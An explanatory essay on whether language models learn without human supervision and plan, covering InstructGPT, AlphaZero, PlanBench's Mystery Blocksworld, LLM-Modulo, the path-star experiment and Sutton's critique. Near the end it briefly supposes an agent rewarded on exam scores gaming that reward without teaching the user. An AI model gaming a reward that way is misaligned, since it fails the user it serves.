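# Can large language models learn without human supervision, and can they plan?

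## How a language model is trained, prompted and given feedback

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers now also let them write and run code, browse the web and work through long tasks without human input along the way. This has made two older questions more pressing: can these models learn without human supervision, and can they plan? Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "learn", "supervise" and "plan". These words are easier to define once you know how the models work.

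### Prediction, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and the model computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it that training adjusts. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a training program runs through an enormous store of text and keeps shifting the weights so that the tokens which really came next would have had higher probabilities. For a text of $T$ tokens, it tries to make this sum small:

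$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6.

No person has to mark the answers, because the text contains them. But people wrote the text, and engineers chose which text to use. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) stress in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that this kind of learning needs a source of data and a way of turning data into exercises, and that both usually take considerable human expertise.

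The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the context changes. The context is the text the model can read while it works, and consists of the user's prompt, the model's own output so far, and the results of any actions. The model can also use it as scratch paper. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, note that a model that adds tokens to its own context can in principle run any algorithm before it answers. "Reasoning" models make heavy use of this ability by writing out intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains have come increasingly from such extra computation during use and from training after pretraining, and less from size alone.

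A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is a different thing from doing what it is told. Ask it for the capital of France and it may well continue with more quiz questions. The classic remedy is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied to OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and went through three steps:

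1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on these demonstrations. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training shifted the weights towards answers with high scores.

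The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original with 175 billion. A small amount of human judgement made a large difference, but to a model that had already been trained on a great deal of human text.

### Reinforcement learning and agents

Scoring answers and shifting the weights towards the better ones is a case of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Four terms from it matter here. The state is the situation the learner is in, an action is something it can do there, and the reward is a number that scores what it did. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward:

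$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\right]$$

$r_0$ is the reward at the first step, and $r_T$ is the reward at the last. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that might happen when the learner follows the policy, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

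When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the context is the state, and the action is either the next token or the whole reply. InstructGPT's reward came from a model trained to imitate human raters. In a newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) contrasts a "one-shot" chatbot with an agent, which interprets an instruction, chooses an action, observes the outcome, and updates its internal state or memory before acting again. For example, an agent fixing a bug might edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit the file again.

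### Planning: a truck in Paris and a parcel for London

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For example, a truck and a parcel are in Paris, and the parcel has to get to London. The truck can pick up the parcel, drive, and drop the parcel off. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) includes a formal version of this kind of problem, called Transport, in which every action has preconditions and effects. To pick up the parcel, the truck must be in the same place and have room for it. Afterwards, the parcel is in the truck and no longer at that place. To drive, the truck needs a road between the two cities. The plan is to pick up the parcel in Paris, drive to London and drop it off. If the truck drives to London first, the pick-up fails because the parcel is still in Paris.

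This puzzle has six states, because the truck can be in two places and the parcel in three (Paris, London or the truck). With ten cities, ten parcels and a truck big enough to hold them all, there are about 259 billion. That is too many for a planner to list. A classical planner, a search program that works from the formal description, uses shortcuts to look at only a small share of them.

Whether a plan is valid depends on the rules. In the related puzzle Logistics, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines it, trucks may not leave their city and only aeroplanes connect airports, so the three-step plan above would fail. The difficulty of a test also depends on whether it requires the best plan or any valid one. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) cites the standard results that finding the best Logistics plan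 is NP-complete, while finding a valid one is easy. NP-complete means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, whereas delivering one parcel at a time is enough for a valid plan. If a model produces valid but wasteful Logistics plans, they show that it can keep track of preconditions, but little about how well it can search.

Making a plan is also separate from carrying it out and from revising it. If the truck gets to Calais and the tunnel is shut, the driver needs a new plan that starts from Calais, perhaps with a ferry in it. A route-finding program makes plans but doesn't carry them out. An agent might reach London without any plan, by trying one action at a time and reading what happened. Its success would be good evidence that it can act and recover, but weak evidence that it can work out a route in advance. Recovery is also a separate skill. The *International AI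 Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025, says leading systems still struggled with recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

All of this assumes that the planner knows how the world responds to each action. Dupoux and colleagues observe that if it knows this exactly, and the world is simple enough, it can derive the best sequence of actions without learning. Otherwise, it has to act and learn from the feedback.

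### Three feedback loops

In a feedback loop, the result of an action changes later actions. For a language model, that change can happen in three places.

One way feedback can affect a model is through its context. An error message, for example, becomes part of the text the model reads and changes its next attempt. This context loop can run many times within a task, but the information is lost when the task ends and the context is cleared.

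A language model can also use a written memory that lasts between tasks. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager. A language model proposed a series of tasks, repeated prompting improved the attempts, and skills that passed a check were saved in a library for reuse, all without changing the model's weights. Failed attempts can also contribute to such a memory. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Recon-Act, a web agent in which one team of models extracts general tools from successful and failed attempts and another team uses those tools to plan again.

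The third place a lesson can be stored is the model's weights, where it affects every later use of the model without having to be looked up. Developers usually run this feedback loop before release, often with people taking part. In the InstructGPT procedure, contractors can rank the newest model's outputs, and the team can train a new reward model on those rankings, then use it to train a new language model. Learning during use while retaining earlier learning is called continual learning, and it is a separate research problem.

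Some of the dispute over whether language models learn is about which kinds of adaptation count as learning. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially *nothing*". Silver and Sutton count adaptation by any means, in the weights or in the context, as part of reinforcement learning. An agent that fixes its bug after reading the error message has therefore learned something by Silver and Sutton's definition, but not by Dupoux and colleagues'. They disagree much less about the facts, since Silver and Sutton also say that in typical use little or no information carries over from one episode to the next.

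### What people supply, with AlphaZero as the yardstick

"Without human supervision" is just as ambiguous. People can supply the training data, the tasks, and the reward or check, and they can decide when to train and when to stop. A system can do without people for one of these and depend on them entirely for the others.

Silver and Sutton distinguish between rewards in which an expert judges an action in advance and "grounded" rewards, which measure the action's effects. A person can give either kind. An expert who reads a cake recipe and marks it is giving the first, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was good is giving a grounded reward.

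AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a useful yardstick because it did without so much. Its forerunner AlphaGo had at first learned from databases of games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. AlphaZero saw no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random weights and had it play against itself. Its network takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. Before each move in training, a search runs 800 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and returns better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game is over the rules give the result $z$: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

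$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the forecast closer to the actual result, the second brings the network's choice of moves closer to what the search found, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games, so planning generates the training data, and training on that data improves later planning. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, and later played 100 games against it without losing any.

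People still did a good deal, as a comparison with InstructGPT makes plain.

| Human input | InstructGPT | AlphaZero (chess) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Internet text, then contractors' demonstrations | None: 44 million games against itself |
| Tasks | Prompts from customers and contractors | People chose the game; self-play produced the positions |
| Reward or check | Contractors' rankings, through a reward model | The rules of chess, which score each finished game |
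| When to train and stop | The OpenAI team | The DeepMind team, which set 700,000 training steps |

The DeepMind team also matched the network to the grid of the board, scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and capped the length of games, none of which is chess strategy. The rules helped most, because they were used both to score the games and to give the search a perfect simulator, in which AlphaZero could try any move and see exactly what position followed.

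Few tasks outside games come with anything like that. Hughes and colleagues point out that the rules keep the search manageable, and that this kind of self-play cannot discover new science by itself. Silver and Sutton are far more optimistic about learning from experience, but they concede that AlphaZero and similar systems never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. AlphaZero therefore sets a high standard for learning without human data, but a rather low one for everything else. A language model that starts from human text falls short of that data standard however it is trained later, but it could still match AlphaZero on tasks or rewards.

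### The two theses

The sceptical case against language models consists of two claims.

The **planning thesis** is that a language model on its own cannot reliably find a long sequence of actions that leads to a goal. On this view, when a model seems to do so, it is reproducing plans like those in its training data, or an outside person or program is doing the searching or checking.

The **feedback thesis** is that a language model lacks the feedback it would need to keep teaching itself, and that it learns only because people arrange the data, tasks, rewards and training runs.

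Dupoux and colleagues summarize the feedback thesis by writing that current systems have "outsourced" learning to human experts. Silver also considers human data insufficient. According to Physics World, he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that supplying existing human knowledge does not answer AI's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". He concludes that AI should learn from experience, and he and Sutton think today's technology is already a strong enough foundation for this. Defenders of language models go further and say that reinforcement learning, tools and memory already provide both planning and feedback.

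The planning thesis concerns what a model can do on its own. If a model gives the parcel puzzle to a classical planner and reads back the answer, the combined system has planned, but the model itself has only translated. That counts as planning for people who care what a deployed system can do, but not for people who want to know what the network has learned.

The theses about learning and planning both apply to experiments. Hughes and colleagues follow an account of science as a cycle of making a hypothesis, testing it against evidence and updating one's knowledge with the result. Choosing a good test takes planning, because the informative observation may be many steps away. For example, someone may have to get a truck to Dieppe to find out whether the ferry there takes trucks. Learning from the test takes feedback, because the result has to make a lasting change in the learner.

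Machine learning already treats choosing examples and learning from them as separate tasks. In active learning, an algorithm picks the examples about which the model is most uncertain and requests their labels, while a different procedure updates the weights, as *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains. A learner needs to plan in order to choose well what to try, and it needs feedback to learn from the result.

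The link between learning and planning is looser than it sounds, though. A classical planner solves the parcel puzzle without learning anything from it, and a system can learn good habits from rewards without ever looking ahead, so evidence for one thesis is not automatically evidence for the other. Some useful experiments also need no plan. AlphaZero began with random play and learned from it, because a game of chess ends in a score however badly both sides play. Random actions in a chemistry laboratory would seldom produce a new drug. A learner most needs to plan in settings like this, where feedback is rare and delayed.

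## The case that language models do not plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, began testing language models on planning problems in 2022. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) he concludes that they do not plan, and that what looks like planning is "approximate retrieval".

Unlike a database, which returns stored records unchanged, a language model only predicts a likely continuation, so it blends many of the texts it was trained on and may not reproduce any of them exactly. Kambhampati thinks this explains both its creativity and its hallucinations. This blending could also explain a correct answer to the parcel puzzle. The training text contains many deliveries in which someone loads a vehicle, drives it and unloads it, so the model may give the steps in that order even if it has not worked out why the loading must come first.

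He compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think. A good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has studied interview questions, and language models have read far more of them than any candidate has.

Kambhampati grants that fine-tuning a model on many solved problems may improve its guesses, but says it only turns a planning task into a memory task. His talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024) caricatures the method as having a classical planner solve a trillion block-stacking problems, training GPT-4 on the solutions, then asking it to guess the solution to one more. But people also learn to plan by practising. If every success after training counts as retrieval, no score could refute the claim. Testing it requires problems on which a model that plans would score differently from one that retrieves solutions.

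Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) add an argument from computing time in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. A model takes about the same time to produce each token whether the question is easy or hard. A search program can run indefinitely on some yes-or-no questions in logic, yet a model that answers in one word answers them as fast as any other question, so they conclude that it must be guessing. This argument is convincing for one-word answers but much less so for a model that first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, because its computation grows with what it writes. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that step-by-step prompts and training change the original task. This is fair when a person supplies the steps, but not when the model produces them itself.

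The last argument is that readers easily mistake knowledge about planning for a working plan. Kambhampati separates knowing the available actions and the usual recipes from assembling them into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. Language models are good at the first. A model asked for a wedding plan will give a sensible list with a venue, a caterer and a photographer. The list could require the photographer to be in two places at noon, but people don't notice because they don't follow it literally. Kambhampati's own example is a wave of travel guidebooks extracted mostly from language models, which disappointed buyers who had taken them for usable plans.

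### Stacking blocks under false names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from Kambhampati's group, could distinguish planning from retrieval. It has about 26,250 prompts covering eight tasks, such as producing a valid plan, finding an optimal plan, predicting the result of a series of actions, and replanning after an unexpected change. Each prompt states the rules in full, so a model needs no outside knowledge. One program generates the problems and another checks the answers, so a plan can't pass just because it sounds reasonable.

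The main setting is Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If you start with "A on B", you take C off A and put A on B, but then you can't lift B onto C without taking A off again. If you start with "B on C", you bury A under both other blocks. A good plan has to take both goals into account from the start. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and Kambhampati's talk gives it as an early case on which language models failed.

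"Mystery" Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names with misleading words. A block with nothing on it has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block in the hand has "pain".

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A | C craves A |
| Goal | A is on B, B is on C | A craves B, B craves C |
| Step 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
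| Step 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| Step 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| Step 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Step 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Step 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. These changes don't affect a classical planner, which works only from the rules. The computer scientist Drew McDermott put similarly disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs didn't depend on a particular domain. The new names should make little difference to a language model that plans from the rules in its prompt, but a model that relies on retrieval would lose most of the cues it uses.

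In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison on GPT-4, the best model they tested. They used Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and some prompts included a solved example. In the last column below, the example also gave the state before and after every action, and GPT-4 had to do the same in its answer.

| Valid plans from GPT-4 | No example | One example | Example with states |
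|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 210 of 600 | 206 of 600 | 214 of 600 |
| Mystery, misleading words | 1 of 600 | 26 of 600 | 54 of 600 |
| Mystery, random strings | 0 of 600 | 12 of 600 | – |
| Logistics | 15 of 200 | 28 of 200 | – |

GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. Newer models from early 2024 showed the same pattern. Kambhampati and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 ordinary problems without an example, and none of the 600 disguised ones. People did better. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 volunteers one ordinary problem each, 39 found a valid plan. According to Kambhampati's talk, all five people who tried a disguised problem solved it, though the sample was tiny and each could earn a $15 bonus.

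All these scores predate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, so they don't show how well current systems plan. They are strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar names, but weaker evidence that it did nothing else. Meaningful names help people keep track of a problem too, and the rise from 26 to 54 when GPT-4 wrote out the states is hard to explain by familiar words.

The fine-tuning result can also be read in more than one way. With a single example in the prompt, GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 Blocksworld test problems. After Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems, it solved 122. They call this effect limited, and it is compared with a classical planner, but it is a large improvement over GPT-3's earlier result.

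### LLM-Modulo: the model guesses and a program checks

Kambhampati doesn't conclude that language models are useless for planning. He wants them to supply ideas, and wants something more reliable to check those ideas. His group calls this arrangement LLM-Modulo, and it works as a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translation step, for which a language model will often do, puts the plan into the form that each critic needs.
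3. The critics examine it. "Hard" critics check correctness, for example whether every action's preconditions hold or whether a trip stays within budget. "Soft" critics judge matters of style and preference, and may themselves be language models.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller pools the complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

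A complaint can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every error and suggest a repair. People help write the rules of a new domain, and users help fill in the details of their own problem, but Kambhampati deliberately keeps both out of the loop because he worries about the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but it was stopping when its trainer gave involuntary cues. Similarly, a person who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the model reaches it may be doing the planning.

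Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed at first, using a plan checker called VAL as the critic and allowing up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 problems in Blocksworld and 35 of 50 in Logistics, and its successes took between three and four rounds on average. In Mystery Blocksworld, it solved only 5 of 50. The 41 Blocksworld successes are 82% of the problems GPT-4 had first failed, although Kambhampati and colleagues describe the result as an improvement to 82%. If those 50 failures were typical, GPT-4 with the loop would solve nearly nine in ten Blocksworld problems overall.

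Any plan that passes the critics in the loop is valid according to the rules they use. But the loop may never produce a valid plan, because it depends on the model's guesses, and criticism helps little if none of them are close. The results also don't show how much GPT-4 gained from the criticism and how much it gained from having more tries.

Kambhampati and colleagues admit that a classical planner would solve these puzzles with far less computation. They defend the loop by arguing that many real problems don't fit the formal language such planners require. In one travel-planning benchmark, requests are written in ordinary English and mix budgets with preferences. With the best prompting methods, GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced acceptable plans only 0.7% of the time, and the loop raised performance about sixfold within ten rounds. The score was still low, but the model was weak and nobody had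 to rewrite the task in formal terms first.

Language models can also help a classical planner directly. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's flawed Blocksworld plans to a program that repairs plans. The program needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 when it started without a plan. The benefit disappeared with Mystery plans. GPT-4's flawed plans therefore contained useful information about the solution, but only when the names in the problem were meaningful.

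### LeCun and the missing world model

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who won the Turing Award in 2018, thinks the problem goes deeper than unreliable guesses. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. To do so, they would need a world model, which takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. If the world model is a function $f$, an agent can start from the present state $\hat{s}_1$ and imagine a whole series of actions:

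$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=f(\hat{s}_t,a_t)$$

Planning is then a search for a series of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ whose predicted final state meets the goal. AlphaZero's search worked much like this, with the rules of chess as a perfect $f$. The driver stuck at Calais does something similar when she imagines driving to Dieppe, pictures a ferry with no room for trucks, and rejects the idea without leaving the car park.

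LeCun believes a useful world model has to come from images, video, audio and other sensor data as well as text. According to Brown, he regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end. He has a stake in this, since he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

One PlanBench task is directly relevant to LeCun's complaint. Given a state and a series of legal actions, a model must predict the resulting state. GPT-4 answered correctly in 191 of 600 Blocksworld cases. This poor result fits LeCun's description of what these systems lack, but it fits his explanation less well, because the prompt contained every rule of this small world and nobody needs video to apply written rules about blocks. GPT-4 had trouble using a world model that the prompt already provided.

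LeCun's argument is strongest for robots and other systems that deal with the physical world, where nobody can write all the rules into a prompt. It is weaker for an agent that writes software, because the agent can run its code and read the result, so it often doesn't need to predict it. This works only while the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent should foresee the result before it deletes a customer's files, and LeCun is right that acting without such foresight can be dangerous.

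### How training can hide the first step

LeCun has also argued that small errors multiply as a model's output gets longer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this objection assumes the model has learned good next steps and only makes mistakes when carrying them out. They designed a very simple route-finding task to test whether next-token training could fail to teach the right step in the first place.

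The map is a star, with several separate paths leading outwards from a central point and the goal at the end of one of them. Say the centre is 7, and the paths are 7→12→45→31, 7→80→9→66 and 7→23→58→14. The model is given the links in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 66. It should answer 7, 80, 9, 66. An easy way to find this path is to work backwards from the goal. Only 9 leads to 66, only 80 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 80.

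During training, however, the model gets the correct answer up to each token and has to predict only the next one, as in pretraining. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Given "7, 80", the model can find the 9 by looking for the link that starts at 80. It can find the 66 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, because the model uses the part of the answer it has already been given as a cue.

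The cheat doesn't work for the step from 7 to 80, because three links start at 7. This step is the only real decision in the task, and the model now has to learn it from one token. Training on the other tokens could have taught the model to trace the path backwards, but it already predicts them well by cheating, so they change its weights little further. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the result as too weak a training signal for the crucial early decision.

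The remaining training signal does not reward getting most of the chain right. To find the 80, the model must chain several backward look-ups, and if one is wrong, the answer is usually no better than a guess. If each of $l$ look-ups has $|C|$ candidate procedures, there are $|C|^l$ combinations to search, or 100,000 for ten candidates and five look-ups.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models, including a pretrained GPT-2 Large and small models that started from scratch, on 200,000 such maps. Some models were transformers, and others used a newer architecture called Mamba. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time. The researchers also checked for the cheat directly by giving the models a random first step. On nearly all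 the maps, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Two changes to the training helped. One was to reverse the answers, so that the model began at the goal and worked back to the centre. Every step was then a simple look-up, and even the models trained from scratch could solve the task. The other was "teacherless" training, which replaces the visible part of the answer with dummy tokens, so that the model has to predict the whole path from the map alone. This worked on some of the easier maps, but in most cases the models couldn't even learn the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently, but accepts it as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

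The experiment shows that a model with the capacity to solve a planning task and plenty of examples can still fail to learn it because of how next-token training presents the answers. It does not show how often this happens in large language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not demonstrate the failure in very large models, have no formal proof of their overall argument, and say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. They conjecture that it affects stories, where an author has to know the ending before writing the opening. They also note that a model might avoid the failure if its earlier training had included routes worked out step by step.

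Current models can get around this particular problem. A reasoning model can trace the path backwards in its scratch work and then write the answer forwards, which amounts to the reversal that worked in the experiment. With a checker, a model that picks among five paths at random would need only five tries on average. But five choices at each of ten junctions give almost ten million routes, so guessing and checking would be impractical unless the model had learned something about where to go. Reinforcement learning could teach it this, because the model would build on its own output instead of a correct answer it can copy from. However, it would still have to reach the goal sometimes to earn a reward.

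## The case that language models cannot learn from experience

Reinforcement learning needs a goal, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on it, thinks language models don't have a goal. He argued this in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which neither man persuaded the other.

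Sutton started from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton answered that this can't count as a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. The training formulas support this point. In pretraining, the text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is the same whatever the model predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning, the average $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is over what happens when the learner follows its policy, so a different policy leads to different events.

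Without a goal, Sutton continues, no output is right or wrong. A chess move is right if it helps to win. Suppose the driver stuck at Calais asks a chatbot whether the ferry from Dieppe takes trucks. Pretraining has taught the chatbot what people tend to write after such a question, which is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no".

If no answer is right, there is also no ground truth, meaning a fact the learner could check its beliefs against. Sutton distinguishes predicting what a person would say from predicting what will happen. A driver who predicts that the ferry will have room can test this by going to Dieppe, whereas a model that predicts what people say about the ferry has learned something about people.

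The last step in the argument is that language models don't learn from surprise. Patel objected that a model will forecast a user's reply if you ask it to. Sutton agreed, but said this isn't really a prediction, because nothing in the model changes when the forecast fails. If the driver finds no room for trucks and tells the chatbot, the correction enters the context and improves the rest of that conversation. But the weights don't change, so the next driver gets the same wrong answer.

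Sutton's claims about goals, right answers and ground truth fit pretraining much better than the training that follows it. InstructGPT was trained on raters' preferences between answers, so it had a right thing to say, even if that was only what the raters liked. Pretraining also involves more surprise than Sutton allows. The penalty $-\log p$ is large exactly when the next token was unexpected, including when that token is part of a reply in a transcript of a conversation. These objections don't affect his point about fixed weights, which concerns what happens after training stops.

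Sutton has since applied the argument to discovery. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs. This objection is much weaker when something outside the model evaluates them, and Sutton accepts that this happens in one field.

### Mathematics and the empirical world

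Patel pointed out that language models trained by reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the same method shouldn't work elsewhere. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He described this work as more like standard planning.

Sutton explained the difference further in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast with his former student Javed. In a game, the rules determine what each move does. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean computes what remains to be proved after each step. A program can work out these consequences without observing anything, so it can search through them. In the physical world, a learner has to find out what its actions do.

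This is a large concession, because it limits Sutton's claim that language models lack goals and ground truth to cases where the consequences of an action have to be learned by observation. The driver, for example, can compute the distance from Calais to Dieppe, but he has to ask or go there to learn about the ferry. A lot of useful work involves both kinds of problem. Whether a program passes its tests is nearly as definite as whether a proof is valid, but whether customers will like the program is an empirical question.

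Sutton also told Sequoia that AI has no examples of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which his own paper with Silver cites, is one. It learned a model of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi, and planned with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend. People plan a trip with abstractions such as "take a plane to Edmonton", without working out what will happen in each successive second.

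### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton had described their alternative earlier in 2025. They want to combine the breadth of language models with the ability of programs like AlphaZero to discover knowledge for themselves, which they think the field lost when it turned to human data. They argue that human data is running out, and that data from any fixed synthetic method will soon be too easy for an improving agent. Data from the agent's own experience doesn't have this problem, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would. AlphaZero, for instance, played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

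An agent of this kind would differ from a chatbot in four ways. First, it would learn from one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health agent that follows someone's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices for months and adjusts its advice to the trends. Such an agent could take steps that bring no benefit for a long time, or even do some harm at first.

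But how would it know which of its thousands of actions had helped? AlphaZero could wait for the result, because a chess game is soon over. Sutton's answer to Patel was temporal-difference learning, his own best-known method. The learner keeps a value function $V$, which forecasts the total reward still to come from each state, and corrects it after every step:

$$V(s_t)\leftarrow V(s_t)+\alpha\left[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\right]$$

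The part in square brackets measures surprise, the difference between how good things look now, counting any reward just received, and how good they looked a moment ago. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the learner moves its forecast. Suppose a chess program estimates a 50% chance of winning, captures a queen, and then raises its estimate to 70%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and we ignore $\gamma$, the program raises its forecast for the earlier position from 50% to 52%. The same surprise also reinforces the capture, long before the game ends.

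Patel asked about someone starting a company, who might wait ten years for the payoff. Sutton said the same principle applies, and each sign of progress rewards the steps that led to it. This works if the forecasts of success are reasonably accurate. A chess program can improve its forecasts by playing millions of games, but a founder may see only one company through to the end. Her belief that an early customer is a good sign probably comes from what she has learned about other people's companies, and a language model gets that kind of knowledge from text.

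The experiential agent would also act on the world directly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that language models have begun to do this, by running code and reading the results, or by using a computer through the same interface as a person. They also want agents to read environmental sensors, point telescopes or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The agent's rewards would come from the effects of its actions. Silver and Sutton argue that when an expert judges actions in advance, the agent can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They see many other signals that could serve as rewards, such as exam results, energy consumption, profit and heart rate. The difficulty is choosing among them, and they propose that users help. If a user said "help me learn Spanish", a neural network would turn this into a reward based on her exam results, then adjust the reward according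 to how satisfied she said she was. A little human input would guide a lot of learning. This is far less supervision than InstructGPT had, but people would still need to set the task and correct the reward, because an agent rewarded for exam results might prepare the user for the exam without teaching her much Spanish. Silver and Sutton expect trial and error to fix many such mistakes, but this isn't guaranteed.

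Finally, the agent's planning and reasoning would not have to follow human thought. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for computation. They also worry that a system trained on human reasoning would inherit its errors. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond both by testing their ideas against the world, and an agent could do the same with a world model that it keeps correcting. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, for example, it would predict how each was likely to affect the user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton admit that such an agent may be harder to interpret.

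Silver and Sutton ran no experiments for this paper. Their evidence comes from earlier systems such as AlphaZero and AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover. Those systems could practise as fast as computers could run them. Experience in the physical world takes longer, and they themselves note that a drug trial can't be completed overnight.

### A world too big to learn in advance

By 2026, Sutton and Javed based their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. For example, neither of the two largest AI systems can hold a full model of the other, because they are equally complex. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best with ones that suit the part of the world it is in. Nobody can know in advance which part that will be, so the agent has to keep learning.

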